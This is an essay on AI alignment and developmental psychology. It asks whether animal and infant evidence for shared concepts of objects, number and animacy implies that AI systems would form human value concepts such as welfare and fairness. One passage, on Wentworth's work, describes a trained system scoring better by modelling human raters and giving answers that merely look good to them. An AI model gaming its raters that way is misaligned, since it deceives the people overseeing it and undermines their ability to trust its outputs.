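# Do Shared Perceptual Concepts Imply Shared Value Concepts? Objects, Number and Animacy Compared with Welfare, Fairness, Consent and Personhood

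## Background: values, world models and core knowledge

Conceptual convergence occurs when different minds independently arrive at the same concept. It differs from inheritance, where two species have a concept because a common ancestor had it, and from copying, where one mind picks up a concept from another. Philosophers of language and of science have long argued over how much convergence to expect. The question also matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because AI systems would be far easier to instruct if they formed human concepts on their own.

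Much of the evidence for shared concepts concerns objects, number and animacy, which is the difference between things that move and act by themselves and things that do not. Human infants and some very different animals seem to represent all three in similar ways. The three are called "perceptual concepts" here for convenience, though it is debatable whether they are strictly perceptual. Some people take the similarity as a sign that any capable mind would form the concepts that humans use. But much of what people care about involves other questions, such as whether someone is well off, whether a division was fair, whether a patient agreed to an operation and who counts as a person. The concepts needed to answer these questions are value-laden, meaning that using them correctly depends at least partly on what matters, is owed or is permitted. To judge whether findings about objects and number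 are relevant to value-laden concepts, a reader needs some alignment theory, a hypothesis about how information about the world can be compressed, and some developmental psychology.

### Diamonds in an unfamiliar physics

Any agent that plans needs a model of its surroundings, and most of what the model contains is inferred. For example, a person infers that a tree is there from the light that reaches the eye. The tree is a latent variable, something that a mind or model posits to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Goals about the outside world refer to latent variables, which causes problems when the model changes.

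De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described an agent that starts with a classical model of physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer fundamental and may not appear in the model at all, so the agent can no longer work out which states of the world satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of entities and states in an agent's model.

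He also tried to repair the goal using a function that translates states of the new model back into states of the old one, so that the agent can score a new state by translating it and applying the old goal. In his test case, an agent has the goal of standing at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that the corridor has five. A simple search found a translation that matched the ends of the two corridors and split the middle square of the longer one about evenly between the two inner squares of the shorter. The agent would still head for the right-hand end, as one would hope. But the two models were nearly the same to begin with, and de Blanc called the method ad hoc and computationally infeasible for large ontologies.

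The best-known illustration of the harder case is an AI told to make diamonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, sets the task of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. Diamond is a deliberately simple target. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. Nobody disputes that definition as people dispute definitions of justice, so any remaining difficulty cannot come from the complexity of human values.

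Much of the problem remains. The programmers can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but there may be something unknown beneath the quarks. Even if they know the physics perfectly, they may not know which parts of the AI's model represent diamonds, because a model learned from data comes without labels. Ontology identification is the task of finding the things that a goal is about in a model whose form nobody fixed in advance.

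Arbital describes one failure in detail. The programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict the AI to hypotheses in which the universe is a huge system of classical atoms, so that a simple routine can always count the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The AI then sees the results of quantum experiments, which no ordinary classical universe would produce. But a classical universe could produce them if it contained an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulated quantum physics and fed the output to the AI's camera. The AI has no better hypothesis, so it settles on that one and tries to maximise diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer. Nobody can predict what it would do as a result. It would place no value on diamonds in the real world, because its goal covers only diamonds whose carbon atoms are fundamental.

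Common sense suggests that the agent should decide that "carbon" meant nuclei with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding (a utility function is the rule an agent uses to score outcomes) and had no formula for it. The step can also involve a choice that can't be made from the physical facts alone. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The definition quoted above includes carbon-14 by stipulation, but only someone who already knew about neutrons would have thought to stipulate this. Arbital compares this to the case of the chimpanzee, where someone could know every relevant fact about its brain and abilities and still have to decide whether the category "person", as something to care about, includes it.

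Discovering new physics could cause this problem, but Arbital predicted that the problem would arise much earlier, as soon as an AI system found a more efficient way to represent what it already knew.

### The pointers problem

Human goals pose the same problem as the diamond goal, but are much less well defined. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes the difficulty in general form. People care about the world and not only about their impressions of it. They want others to be happy, not just to look happy, and they can care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet or hear of. But nobody's values are about quantum fields, and people had values long before anyone had thought of quantum fields. People care about trees, cars and other people, which are latent variables in their own models of the world. A latent variable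 that a person's values depend on, such as whether someone is well off, is a value variable.

These two observations are in tension because values concern how things actually are, but people frame them in terms of a model that may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. Since ghosts don't exist, it is unclear what an AI should do to help. The pointers problem is the question of what, if anything, in the world or in another mind's model corresponds to a given latent variable, and what "corresponds" should mean.

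Asking people for their preferences does not solve this problem. In the essay's opening example, an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in an obscure place, but the pictures happen not to show it, so the person ranks that world level with a peaceful one. If the pictures do show mass graves, probably in news footage, the person ranks the world low, and the AI may conclude that people want genocides to go unreported. Observing behavior has a similar limit, because people's choices don't show how much they value the happiness of those whom the choices never affect. The AI also can't simply adopt the human's world model, since it would adopt the mistakes too. If it keeps a better model of its own, that model may not contain the human's variables.

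Wentworth thought some cases were less bad than the ghosts. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and looking closely at one tree yields information about others. An alien with a radically different model could notice the same pattern, because noticing it improves prediction. So some latent variables do correspond to structure in the world, and it would help a great deal to know which ones.

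### The natural abstraction hypothesis

One proposed answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which has two parts. The first is that the world permits low-dimensional summaries, meaning that for most physical systems, a few numbers hold nearly all the information that makes a difference to anything far away. The second is that many different kinds of mind will find and use roughly the same summaries. A natural abstraction is a high-level concept that many different minds would form because of how the world is structured.

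The temperature of a gas is the usual example. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, each with its own position and velocity. Take two portions of a gas at thermal equilibrium, some distance apart. Someone who knew the exact motion of every molecule in one portion could work out the temperature of both. They would learn nothing else about the other portion except a few bulk quantities such as pressure, because countless collisions have erased any other information one portion carried about the other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) treats temperature as a standard case of a variable that one agent can always recover from another's model, and proves exact conditions for this. As for the second part of the hypothesis, a creature or machine that has to predict the gas from outside will end up tracking something equivalent to temperature, because hardly anything else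 about the molecules helps it do so.

This makes the problem facing De Blanc's agent look less hopeless. The agent's goal depended on atoms, which disappeared from its physics, but temperature remained. A goal tied to temperature, rather than to the particles it summarizes, would still have had something to refer to.

Solid objects can be described compactly in the same way. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth used the example of the water bottle beside him. Six numbers specify its position and orientation, and a few more describe its lid, although the bottle contains an astronomical number of particles.

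The summaries that many minds share may not be the concepts people use. In the interview, Wentworth made the further guess that they are, "for the most part", and allowed that some human concepts may miss the natural boundaries. He suggested that a sign of this would be a word that confuses people whenever they try to use it with one another, because no two of them have quite the same concept. His evidence that most concepts do match the boundaries came from how children learn words. By his rough count, a learner who began with every possible way of sorting images into apples and non-apples would need about two to the power of a million examples to find the right one, whereas babies need one or two. Babies must therefore start with a very short list of candidates, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from. This is a good argument that babies and the adults who teach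 them share a list, but a weaker one about minds in general, since babies and adults also share a kind of brain. Wentworth said that his mathematics did not yet address which agents the hypothesis covers.

The idea appeals to alignment researchers because, if value variables are natural abstractions, a capable AI system will already have something like them in its model. Ontology identification would then only require finding variables that already exist. In an AXRP interview, Wentworth said that even a good general account of abstraction would enormously narrow the range of possible values an AI had to consider.

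### Core knowledge

A claim about many kinds of mind needs many kinds of mind to test it on, and until recently infants and animals were nearly all there was. The most influential account of what they have in common comes from Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard University. Core knowledge is her term for a small set of early-developing, evolutionarily old systems, each of which represents one domain. In *What Babies Know* (2022) she argues for six:

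- objects, which infants expect to hold together, to follow continuous paths and to move one another only by contact;
- places, that is, the layout of the surroundings through which one finds one's way;
- number, in the sense of the approximate size of a collection, without counting;
- geometric forms, the shapes by which one thing differs from another;
- agents, who cause their own movements and act for goals;
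- social beings, who engage with one another and share experiences.

Animacy has no entry of its own and falls mostly under agents. Nor does the list include a separate system for fairness or consent.

The six systems appear early in infancy, mostly before speech, and keep working throughout life. Each handles little outside its own domain and operates automatically, without awareness. Spelke places them between perception and explicit belief. A core system represents an object hidden behind a screen as still there, which goes beyond what the eye receives, but it does not give a person a theory they could state or revise. Some of her colleagues attribute more of this to rapid early learning than she does.

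Each system also has signature limits, characteristic points at which it fails, and researchers use these to recognise the same system in a different task, age group or species. Infants' sense of number, for instance, depends on ratio. Fei Xu and Spelke found in 2000 that six-month-olds could tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. The object system has a different limit. In experiments published in 2002, Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Marc Hauser hid crackers one at a time in two containers. Infants of ten and twelve months went for the larger amount when the choice was one against two or two against three, but chose at random with two against four. Ratio cannot explain this failure, since two to four is the same ratio as one to two. The infants seem to have failed because four is more separate objects than they can keep in mind at once. A distinctive pattern of failure is better evidence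 than success of which system is at work, because a mind can get a right answer in many ways. Much of the case that animals share these systems with people rests on finding the same patterns of failure in both.

### The concepts to compare

The perceptual concepts are these:

- Object: a bounded body that holds together, moves as a whole and continues to exist out of sight.
- Number: how many things there are in a collection, at least roughly.
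- Animacy: whether a thing moves and acts by itself, as a beetle does and a pebble does not.

Human values depend heavily on these value-laden ones:

- Welfare: how well or badly things are going for someone, from that individual's own side.
- Fairness: whether each party gets the share or the treatment that is due to it.
- Consent: permission that makes acceptable something which would otherwise wrong the person who gives it.
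- Personhood: the standing of a being to whom others owe a special kind of respect for its own sake.

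## The argument from animal minds to human values, step by step

The inference from shared animal concepts to shared human values has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Distantly related species share some concepts, among them object, number and animacy.
2. They share these concepts because they face the same pressures. Each has to predict the same world, and act in it, with a limited brain.
3. AI systems face those pressures too.
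4. Value variables, such as whether someone is well off, are concepts of the same kind.
5. So capable AI systems will form human value variables.

Experiments on animals bear directly on the first premise only, and the next section covers them. The other premises need arguments of their own.

Agreement between minds needs an explanation, and the second premise offers one. *Yes, It's Subjective, But Why All The Crabs?* illustrates the need for one with Bayesian reasoning, the theory of how to revise degrees of belief given evidence. The theory permits someone to believe that the more often the sun has risen, the less likely it is to rise tomorrow. This person would be wrong every morning without breaking any rule of probability. People don't reason like this, and something other than the rules must explain why. Likewise, something must explain why a human infant and a very different animal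 both treat a hidden object as still there. They may have inherited the concept from a common ancestor, or similar pressures may have produced it twice. AI systems have no ancestors, so only similar pressures would give a reason to expect the concept in them.

On the third premise, animals and AI systems clearly share one pressure, which is limited capacity. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes a hypothetical physical model that tracks every molecule in a forest. It could predict the forest perfectly without a concept of a tree, because it never has to leave anything out. Real brains and computers can't handle that much information, so they need compact summaries, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth noted that many neural networks trained only for prediction do represent trees simply, in the activity of one or a few neurons. But animals also have to eat, escape, mate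 and raise young, and a network that predicts images or text does none of this. A concept that animals have because of those needs might never appear in the network.

### Concepts of the same kind

If the first three premises are true, AI systems will probably form the concepts of object, number and animacy. Those premises imply nothing about welfare or consent, which enter the argument only with the fourth. Someone could accept every animal experiment, agree that shared pressures explain the results, and still reject the conclusion. The argument therefore depends mainly on what "the same kind" means.

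On a weak reading the premise is plainly true, since value variables and trees are both latent variables. But there are endless possible latent variables, including whether a particular person would like a particular hat, and nobody expects an octopus to represent that one. The argument works only if the structure of the world determines the boundaries of value concepts, as it does for objects, so that any good predictor would draw them in roughly the same place.

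Some concepts fail this test. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Humean degree of freedom*, described concepts whose application depends on someone's preferences. For example, an AI asked to report any important impact of a plan could predict everything the plan would change and still not know what to report, because which changes are important depends on what someone cares about. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* contrasts concepts that depend on value judgments with those that depend on general relativity. A sufficiently intelligent AI would learn general relativity by studying the world, and would then see a simple definition for any concept whose boundary depends on it. If the boundary depends on value judgments, there may be no simple definition, however much the AI knows about its environment.

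Social concepts raise a further difficulty because creatures can often solve the same social problem in several ways. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), the alignment researcher Nate Soares argued that kindness spread among our ancestors because it helped them have more children, presumably by making alliances easier to form. But a creature could also win allies through a reputation for honesty, by making its thoughts easy to read, or by merging with its allies completely. Even creatures that adopt some of each other's goals could differ in how far they adopt them, how long they stay patient and which kinds of cheating they notice. Soares thought a very different mind would differ in these details and end up with something people would not recognise as niceness.

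Soares was writing about what an AI would come to want, but his point about alternatives also applies to concepts. A hawk that sees a mouse run behind a rock has few alternatives to representing the mouse as still there. Two animals that have to divide a carcass can use a concept of fairness or a rule that the larger one eats first. If the rule works well enough, the pressure to divide food does not by itself produce a concept of fairness.

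### Value variables and values themselves

The conclusion is about the variables that people's values depend on, not the values themselves. Two doctors may agree exactly on how badly off each of two patients is, which is the value variable, but disagree about which patient to treat first because their values differ. An AI that had learned this variable would know how each patient was doing but not whom to treat first.

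Readers have sometimes missed this difference in Wentworth's work, partly because his wording blurred it. *Alignment By Default* gave a chance of about 70% that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a "simple embedding of human values". An embedding is how one thing is encoded in a larger model, and it is simple when short instructions are enough to find that thing, as when a single neuron in a network responds to trees. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, in that it would predict everything they did because of those values, but finding the values in it would require complicated instructions.

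Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", and that a summary of humans would include their values just as a summary of trees includes their branching pattern. He was less sure of this step than of the claim about trees, because values are properties of objects, not objects themselves. How to treat such properties was his largest single source of doubt.

He later explained that the 70% was his probability that two claims are both true, namely that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds and that the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, are natural abstractions. He raised this probability to at least 85%. He was agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, and said that the original essay had communicated the distinction poorly. The 85% is therefore not his estimate that AI systems will learn what people value.

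The figure is also weak evidence about any particular value variable. The case for natural abstractions is strongest for things like trees and cars, and most of the inputs to human values could be natural even if fairness or consent were not. He considered it an empirical question which value-laden concepts are natural, and in which environments, and hoped that researchers would answer it before anyone built an AI far more capable than people. He guessed, without much confidence, that niceness and cooperation were more likely to be natural than human values as a whole. He accepted that the human versions of these might be natural only in environments made up mainly of human minds. That would be much weaker convergence than the kind claimed for objects, which any creature has to deal with.

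### Having a property, representing it and caring about it

A calf with a broken leg is badly off even if no creature has a concept of welfare. A vet who examines the calf represents its welfare and usually cares about it too. A swindler can represent his victim's welfare without caring about it in the same way. He may understand that the loss will ruin his victim and still take the money.

The argument's conclusion is about representing welfare. Evidence that an animal feels pain shows that it has a welfare, but not that it has any concept of welfare. Evidence that one animal helps another is also ambiguous, since the helper may be responding to a cry without representing how the other is doing. It is easy to mistake having a welfare for having the concept, because the animals that researchers study are themselves well or badly off. The same mistake hardly arises with objects, since no one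 would conclude that a pebble has the concept of an object because it is one.

An AI that has a concept of human values may still not care about them. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gave ordinary further training only a 10 to 20% chance of producing an AI that pursued human values, even if the trained network already contained a simple embedding of them. Any data on what people want is at best an approximation. If people rate an AI's answers, for instance, their ratings reflect what looked good to them, including their mistakes. A system trained on the ratings could score well by using its model of human values, but it could score even better by modelling the raters and giving answers that look good to them. Wentworth hoped the data might be noisy enough to hide this strategy from the system but still accurate enough to point it roughly towards human values, though he allowed that no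 such middle range might exist. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term.

In people, representing another's pain and caring about it may be connected by an accident of evolution. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes that our ancestors came to imagine themselves using machinery that had evolved for imagining other apes. This was an easy shortcut for evolution because they and the other apes had the same kind of brain, and it may help explain why people wince when they see someone else injured. Soares made a similar suggestion and added that an AI with a different architecture would be less likely to store its model of human pain in the same format as its model of itself. Both accounts are speculative, and the supplement allows that the true history is probably messier. If they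 are roughly right, an AI could represent human suffering in detail but lack the mechanism that makes most people respond to it with sympathy.

### Forming a concept alone or learning it from people

AI systems could also acquire value variables in a way that has nothing to do with animals. Someone replying to Wentworth compared the concept of a sphere, which most civilizations would have, with that of the exact shape of a human body. Hardly any civilization would think of that shape on its own, but any that dealt with humans would soon have a mental shorthand for it. The commenter doubted that human values are like the sphere, but thought they probably are like the human shape in the ways that matter.

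The offside rule in football is another case, because no alien would invent it independently, but one who wanted to predict matches would have to learn it. Similarly, to predict that a pay cut for some workers and not others will cause a strike, an AI needs something like the workers' idea of fairness, even if that idea is peculiar to humans. This argument would hold even if humans shared no concepts with any other animal.

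So the conclusion could be true even if the fourth premise is false. The animal evidence supports only the claim that minds form these concepts without help. If a system trained on human writing represents fairness, that may well be useful, but it is weak evidence that any mind would form that concept, since people wrote the training material.

An AI that learns concepts from people also learns their disagreements. If a couple gets a civil divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest may say they were never married, while their friends say they were. An AI that predicts what both the priest and the friends would say will represent both concepts of marriage. When someone asks it to contact everyone who was once married, it still has to work out which concept that person means.

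### How far the animal findings should raise confidence

A small calculation can show how much the animal findings support convergence on value variables. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything. There are three hypotheses:

- General convergence: capable minds tend to converge on concepts of every kind, value variables included.
- Perceptual convergence only: they converge on concepts like object, number and animacy, but not on value variables.
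- No convergence: they do not reliably converge on either.

Suppose someone begins with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for these hypotheses, and researchers then find that distant species share the perceptual concepts. Under both hypotheses on which perceptual concepts converge, this finding has a probability of, say, 0.9. If they don't converge, the finding would have to come from coincidence or common ancestry, so its probability is, say, 0.1.

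| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General convergence | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Perceptual convergence only | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| No convergence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the probability of the finding under that hypothesis, then divides by the sum of these products, 0.74. Two hypotheses imply that perceptual concepts converge, and their combined probability rises from 0.80 to 0.97. Only general convergence implies that value variables converge, and its probability rises less, from 0.50 to 0.61.

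Even that modest rise occurs only because the finding nearly eliminates the hypothesis of no convergence, not because it is evidence about values in particular. General convergence and the other remaining hypothesis divide the lost probability in proportion to their starting probabilities, so the ratio between them stays at 5 to 3. More evidence of this sort from experiments on objects and number would add little, because ruling out no convergence completely would raise confidence in value convergence only to 0.625.

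The animal findings do not favour either hypothesis, since both predict them equally well. A defender of the argument might reply that general convergence deserves a higher starting probability because it is simpler, whereas the perceptual hypothesis needs a justification for separating kinds of concept. This is a fair point about starting probabilities, but it means that someone who ended up confident about value variables would be relying largely on their prior view that concepts form a single kind, which is the fourth premise again.

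### Electrons, prime numbers and missing evidence

A concept that no one has found in other animals isn't necessarily unique to humans. No other animal is known to have the concept of an electron or a prime number, yet many people would expect an alien civilization with advanced technology to have both. If the lack of animal evidence doesn't count against convergence on the concept of an electron, it is hard to see why it should by itself count against convergence on welfare.

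This objection succeeds against anyone who treats the lack of animal evidence as a refutation, because the conclusion may have other support. But people who expect aliens to know about electrons have a reason that doesn't involve animals. Electrons have the same charge and mass everywhere, and anyone who investigates chemistry or electricity closely enough will discover them. Prime numbers don't depend on the observer either. For example, nobody can arrange seven pebbles in two or more equal rows with more than one pebble in each.

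Value variables would need an equally good argument. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, may provide one for fairness, since any creatures that bargain with one another repeatedly will face some of the same problems. But human ideas of justice probably also depend on social instincts with a long and partly accidental evolutionary history, and nothing comparable affects the charge of an electron. Electrons are on the same side of Arbital's contrast as general relativity, because a capable enough mind learns about both by studying the world. The fourth premise has to establish that welfare, fairness, consent and personhood are on that side too, which the comparison with electrons can't do.

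Yudkowsky has made a similar distinction. He said he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, but he expected its concepts to differ more from human ones when they concern possible actions, and most when they depend on how the mind that has them works. He counted human values among the concepts that depend heavily on how a mind works. Wentworth replied that an AI might still form some of these concepts to predict people, though it would use them very differently than people do. His reply is about learning from people, so it does not address which concepts a mind would form on its own.

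Evidence for a concept can also be missing either because researchers tested for it and didn't find it, or because nobody has tested. The same illustrative numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose that, after the findings on objects and number, someone tests a distant species for a value-laden concept. The test has a 60% chance of a positive result if convergence is general, and a 10% chance otherwise, because tests can give false positives. A positive result would raise confidence in value convergence from 0.61 to 0.90, and a negative one would lower it to 0.41. If nobody runs the test, confidence stays at 0.61.

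A negative result matters only if the test had a reasonable chance of finding the concept. An experiment that looked for the concept of an electron in crows would almost certainly fail whether or not capable minds converge on it, because crows have no instruments and no chemistry. Suppose the experiment had a 2% chance of a positive result if convergence is general and a 1% chance otherwise. Failure would leave confidence at 0.61, unchanged to two decimal places.

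Whether an animal has a concept depends on its opportunities as well as its abilities. Wentworth gave the example of people on a tropical island who have never seen snow and probably have no concept of it. If someone takes them to a snowy place, they will recognise it at once as a kind of thing. Testing them on the island would show only that they had not encountered snow. For the same reason, a solitary animal that never shares food is a poor subject for a test of fairness. Finding no trace of fairness in a species that hunts in groups and divides the kill would be more informative, because that species would have had both the opportunity to form the concept and a use for it.

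## Objects, number and animacy: what the animal evidence shows

Much of the support for the argument's first premise, that distantly related species share some concepts, comes from experiments on newly hatched domestic chicks. Vallortigara, Regolin and colleagues explain in *Rudiments of mind* why chicks make good subjects. A human baby can do little at birth, and nobody can ethically stop it from seeing faces and objects. A chick walks and sees well soon after hatching, and it can hatch in the dark, so experimenters can control everything it has seen. It also imprints, becoming attached to something it lives with in its first days, normally its mother but in a laboratory perhaps a plastic ball. Because the chick then tries to stay near the ball, experimenters can, without rewarding it with food, find out where it expects the ball to be.

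### Hidden objects

Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, raised each chick alone with a small object and let it practise following the object behind either of two identical opaque screens. In the test, the object disappeared and the chick faced two screens that differed in slant, height or width. Only one could have hidden the object; a screen that was too low, for example, would have left part of it showing. The chicks consistently went to the screen that could have hidden it.

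The chicks apparently remembered that the object still existed and roughly how big it was. Practice doesn't explain their choice, because the practice screens were identical and gave no hint that height or slant mattered. The chicks also didn't need to learn about solid things by handling them, since those that had never touched or pecked at the object did just as well. Earlier, Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) had found in *Perception of partly occluded objects by young chicks* that chicks recognise a partly covered object, which nobody had demonstrated in a bird before.

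Other results are less impressive. *Thinking chickens*, a review of research on the species, concludes that chicks master some but not all aspects of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight. For *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, researchers kept chicks in chambers where the only object they saw was a virtual one, and recorded each chick continuously for up to two weeks. The chicks recognised objects that had surface features but not line drawings of the same objects. So even if a chick hatches expecting hidden things to persist, its ability to recognise a particular thing depends on what it has seen.

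### Sets of two and three

Three balls have a larger total surface area and a longer total outline than two balls of the same size. An animal that prefers the larger set may therefore be responding to these properties, which psychologists call continuous quantities, rather than to number.

In *Arithmetic in newborn chicks*, Rugani and Regolin (2009) raised chicks with five identical objects and, on the third or fourth day, let each chick watch three of the objects disappear behind one screen and two behind another. A group of 17 chicks tended to inspect the screen hiding three. A second group of 16 did the same when the experimenters controlled for total surface area or total outline.

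With 20 more chicks, the experimenters moved some of the objects after hiding them. In one version, four objects went behind the first screen and one behind the second, and then two moved across in full view, leaving two and three. Another version also began with four and one, but only one object moved, leaving three and two. A chick that always chose the screen with more objects at the start would get the first version wrong, and one that always followed the last object to move would get the second wrong. The chicks chose the larger final set in both.

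Larger sets gave a different result. In *Summation of large numerousness by newborn chicks*, Rugani, Regolin and Vallortigara (2011) hid six squares behind one screen and nine behind another, and ten chicks chose the nine about 67% of the time. Eight other chicks chose at random when the six squares were enlarged to match the nine in total area (four chicks) or total perimeter (four chicks). These chicks may have been attracted to larger squares as well as larger sets, so that the two preferences cancelled out. But chicks raised with squares of various sizes also chose at random, in a test of five against ten. Groups of four are too small to prove much, but chicks may well rely partly on area or outline when the sets are large.

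Vallortigara and colleagues describe two experiments that are harder to explain by continuous quantity. In one, chicks grew up with either two or three objects that differed in shape, colour and size. They then chose between a set of two new objects and a set of three, with total surface area and volume equal. Chicks raised with three objects chose three, and chicks raised with two chose two. A general preference for more would not produce that pattern. In the other experiment, chicks learned to peck at a card showing either one circle or two. The experimenters then covered half of each circle on the two-circle card with a black bar, so that both cards had the same visible area. The chicks still responded by number, which they could do only if they took each half-covered circle to be a whole object.

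These chicks had seen objects before, but Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues (2024), in *Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, tested chicks that had never seen anything. They showed the chicks flashing dots and randomly varied the dots' size, outline, density and spread. The chicks could still distinguish two sets when one had three times as many dots as the other.

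A recent replication did not include these controls. In *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks*, Loconsole, Tedaldi and Regolin (2026) gave 70 one-day-old chicks a choice between five things and nine. Half of the chicks had imprinted on a group of seven red balls, and in a six-minute test they spent about a minute longer near nine balls than near five. The other half had spent an hour watching even-numbered sets of shapes on a screen, and they spent nearly a minute longer near the five. The proposed explanation is that nine things can form three equal groups but five can't form any, so a set of five looks irregular to a chick used to even numbers. Neither difference was statistically very strong (p = 0.026 and p = 0.043). The study is good evidence that day-old chicks can tell such sets apart, but not that they do it by number.

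Ruling out every simpler cue is difficult because no single display can equalise everything. If eight dots have the same total area as two, each of the eight must be smaller. This problem arose in a dispute over whether chicks, like many people, associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right. Chicks trained to find food behind a panel with five dots went left when they faced two panels with two dots each, and right when both panels had eight. Shaki and Fischer (2015), in *Newborn chicks need no number tricks*, objected that each control condition left at least one other property free to vary with number. Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues (2016), in *Response*, replied that three conditions had controlled for different properties. To show the same left-right pattern without using number, a chick would have to switch cues between conditions, which is possible but becomes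 less plausible as controls are added.

### Limits that species share

Other species show some of the same signature limits as human infants. For example, many animals struggle to tell three from four. Rugani, Loconsole and Regolin (2017), in *A strategy to improve arithmetical performance in four day-old domestic chicks*, list human infants, salamanders and frogs among those that have failed, and rhesus monkeys, dogs, elephants and mosquitofish among those that have succeeded. Their chicks failed when the objects disappeared one at a time, choosing the larger set only 54% of the time. Other chicks, which saw the same numbers hidden in small groups (two and one against two and two), chose the larger set 65% of the time. Grouping helps human infants in a similar way.

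These limits may depend partly on how the animals are tested. With four against five, grouping was not enough to bring the chicks' overall score reliably above chance. But they had done better than chance in the first five trials, and another group that had two-hour breaks between blocks of trials scored 61%. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with the chicks losing interest. In *Individually distinctive features facilitate numerical discrimination of sets of objects*, chicks failed at three against four when the objects were identical, but a second group succeeded when the objects had distinguishing features. A failure that two species share may therefore come from dull materials or a long session rather than a common system.

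The other limit, ratio, becomes less strict as children grow. Newborns can distinguish two numbers if one is three times the other, and preschool children can distinguish numbers in a ratio of three to four. Birds, monkeys and trained honeybees also do better when two numbers are far apart and worse when both are large. But people's judgments of weight and brightness depend on ratio too, and an animal that compared total areas would probably also have a ratio limit. The limit is therefore good evidence of a shared number sense only when the experiment also controls for area and similar cues.

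### Neurons that respond to number

Brain recordings can help show what an animal is responding to. Nieder's *The Evolutionary History of Brains for Numbers* reviews experiments in which crows saw a set of dots, waited, and then picked out another set with the same number. In an area towards the back of the crow's brain, some neurons fired most for one number and progressively less for numbers further away. A neuron that fires most for three, for example, also responds somewhat to two and four, which explains why crows confuse neighbouring numbers. The neurons responded to dots shown together and to dots shown one after another, and responded less when the crow was about to make a mistake.

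Monkeys have similar neurons in the parietal and frontal areas of the cerebral cortex. Training didn't create these responses, since researchers have also found them in crows and monkeys with no training on number. But neurons in the crow's hippocampus, an area important for memory, did not respond to number. Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues did find number-related changes in the chick hippocampus, but they measured the activity of a gene that neurons switch on when active, not the firing of single cells. The two results don't strictly conflict, though they leave some doubt about which areas are involved.

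There is less evidence from animals more distantly related to us. In zebrafish, a change from three dots to nine increased activity in part of the forebrain, while changes of shape or surface area had little effect. Trained honeybees can put numbers in order and treat an empty display as less than one. *Portia africana*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, becomes less willing to approach if the number of prey at the end of a chase differs from the number at the start, even when experimenters control for the prey's size and arrangement. But when Nieder wrote in 2021, nobody had looked for number neurons in any invertebrate or shown that fish or bees use number as flexibly as crows and monkeys do. Bees had usually learned to pick out one number or to follow one fixed rule.

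### Signs of a living thing

Things that start moving by themselves are usually alive. From about the fifth month, human infants respond to the difference between objects that move by themselves and objects that are pushed, but by then they have seen a lot of movement. *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks* (Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara, 2010) tested newly hatched chicks with no visual experience. The chicks preferred to stay near objects that moved by themselves rather than objects that moved because something had hit them.

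Chicks also respond to the way animals move. In a point-light display, dots mark the joints of a walking animal and everything else is invisible. Lorenzi and Vallortigara report in *Evolutionary and Neural Bases of the Sense of Animacy* that chicks with no visual experience preferred dots moving like a walking hen to the same dots rotating rigidly or moving at random. They showed the same preference for a walking cat, so they can't simply have been recognising their own species. Newborn babies, dogs and marmosets show a similar preference, and several species of fish can distinguish such displays.

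Faces give a third cue. Chicks without visual experience prefer a stuffed hen to one with its parts scrambled, but they like a stuffed polecat as much as the hen. The arrangement of head and neck attracts them. Newborn babies look longer at three dark blobs arranged like eyes and a mouth than at the same blobs upside down.

However, an animal can respond to cues of life without having a concept of a living thing. A toad snaps at a bar that moves lengthwise, like a worm, and avoids the same bar moving sideways. It may only be following a rule that links shape and direction of movement to snapping. A concept of animacy would bring together different cues and lead to further expectations, and chicks and infants sometimes differ in those expectations. Infants look longer when something that seemed alive turns out to be hollow, as if they expected it to have insides, but newly hatched chicks prefer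 hollow objects. Lorenzi and Vallortigara suggest that humans may have to learn from experience that animals have insides. The evidence that chicks and infants share ways of detecting animals is therefore much better than the evidence that they share everything people understand by "animate".

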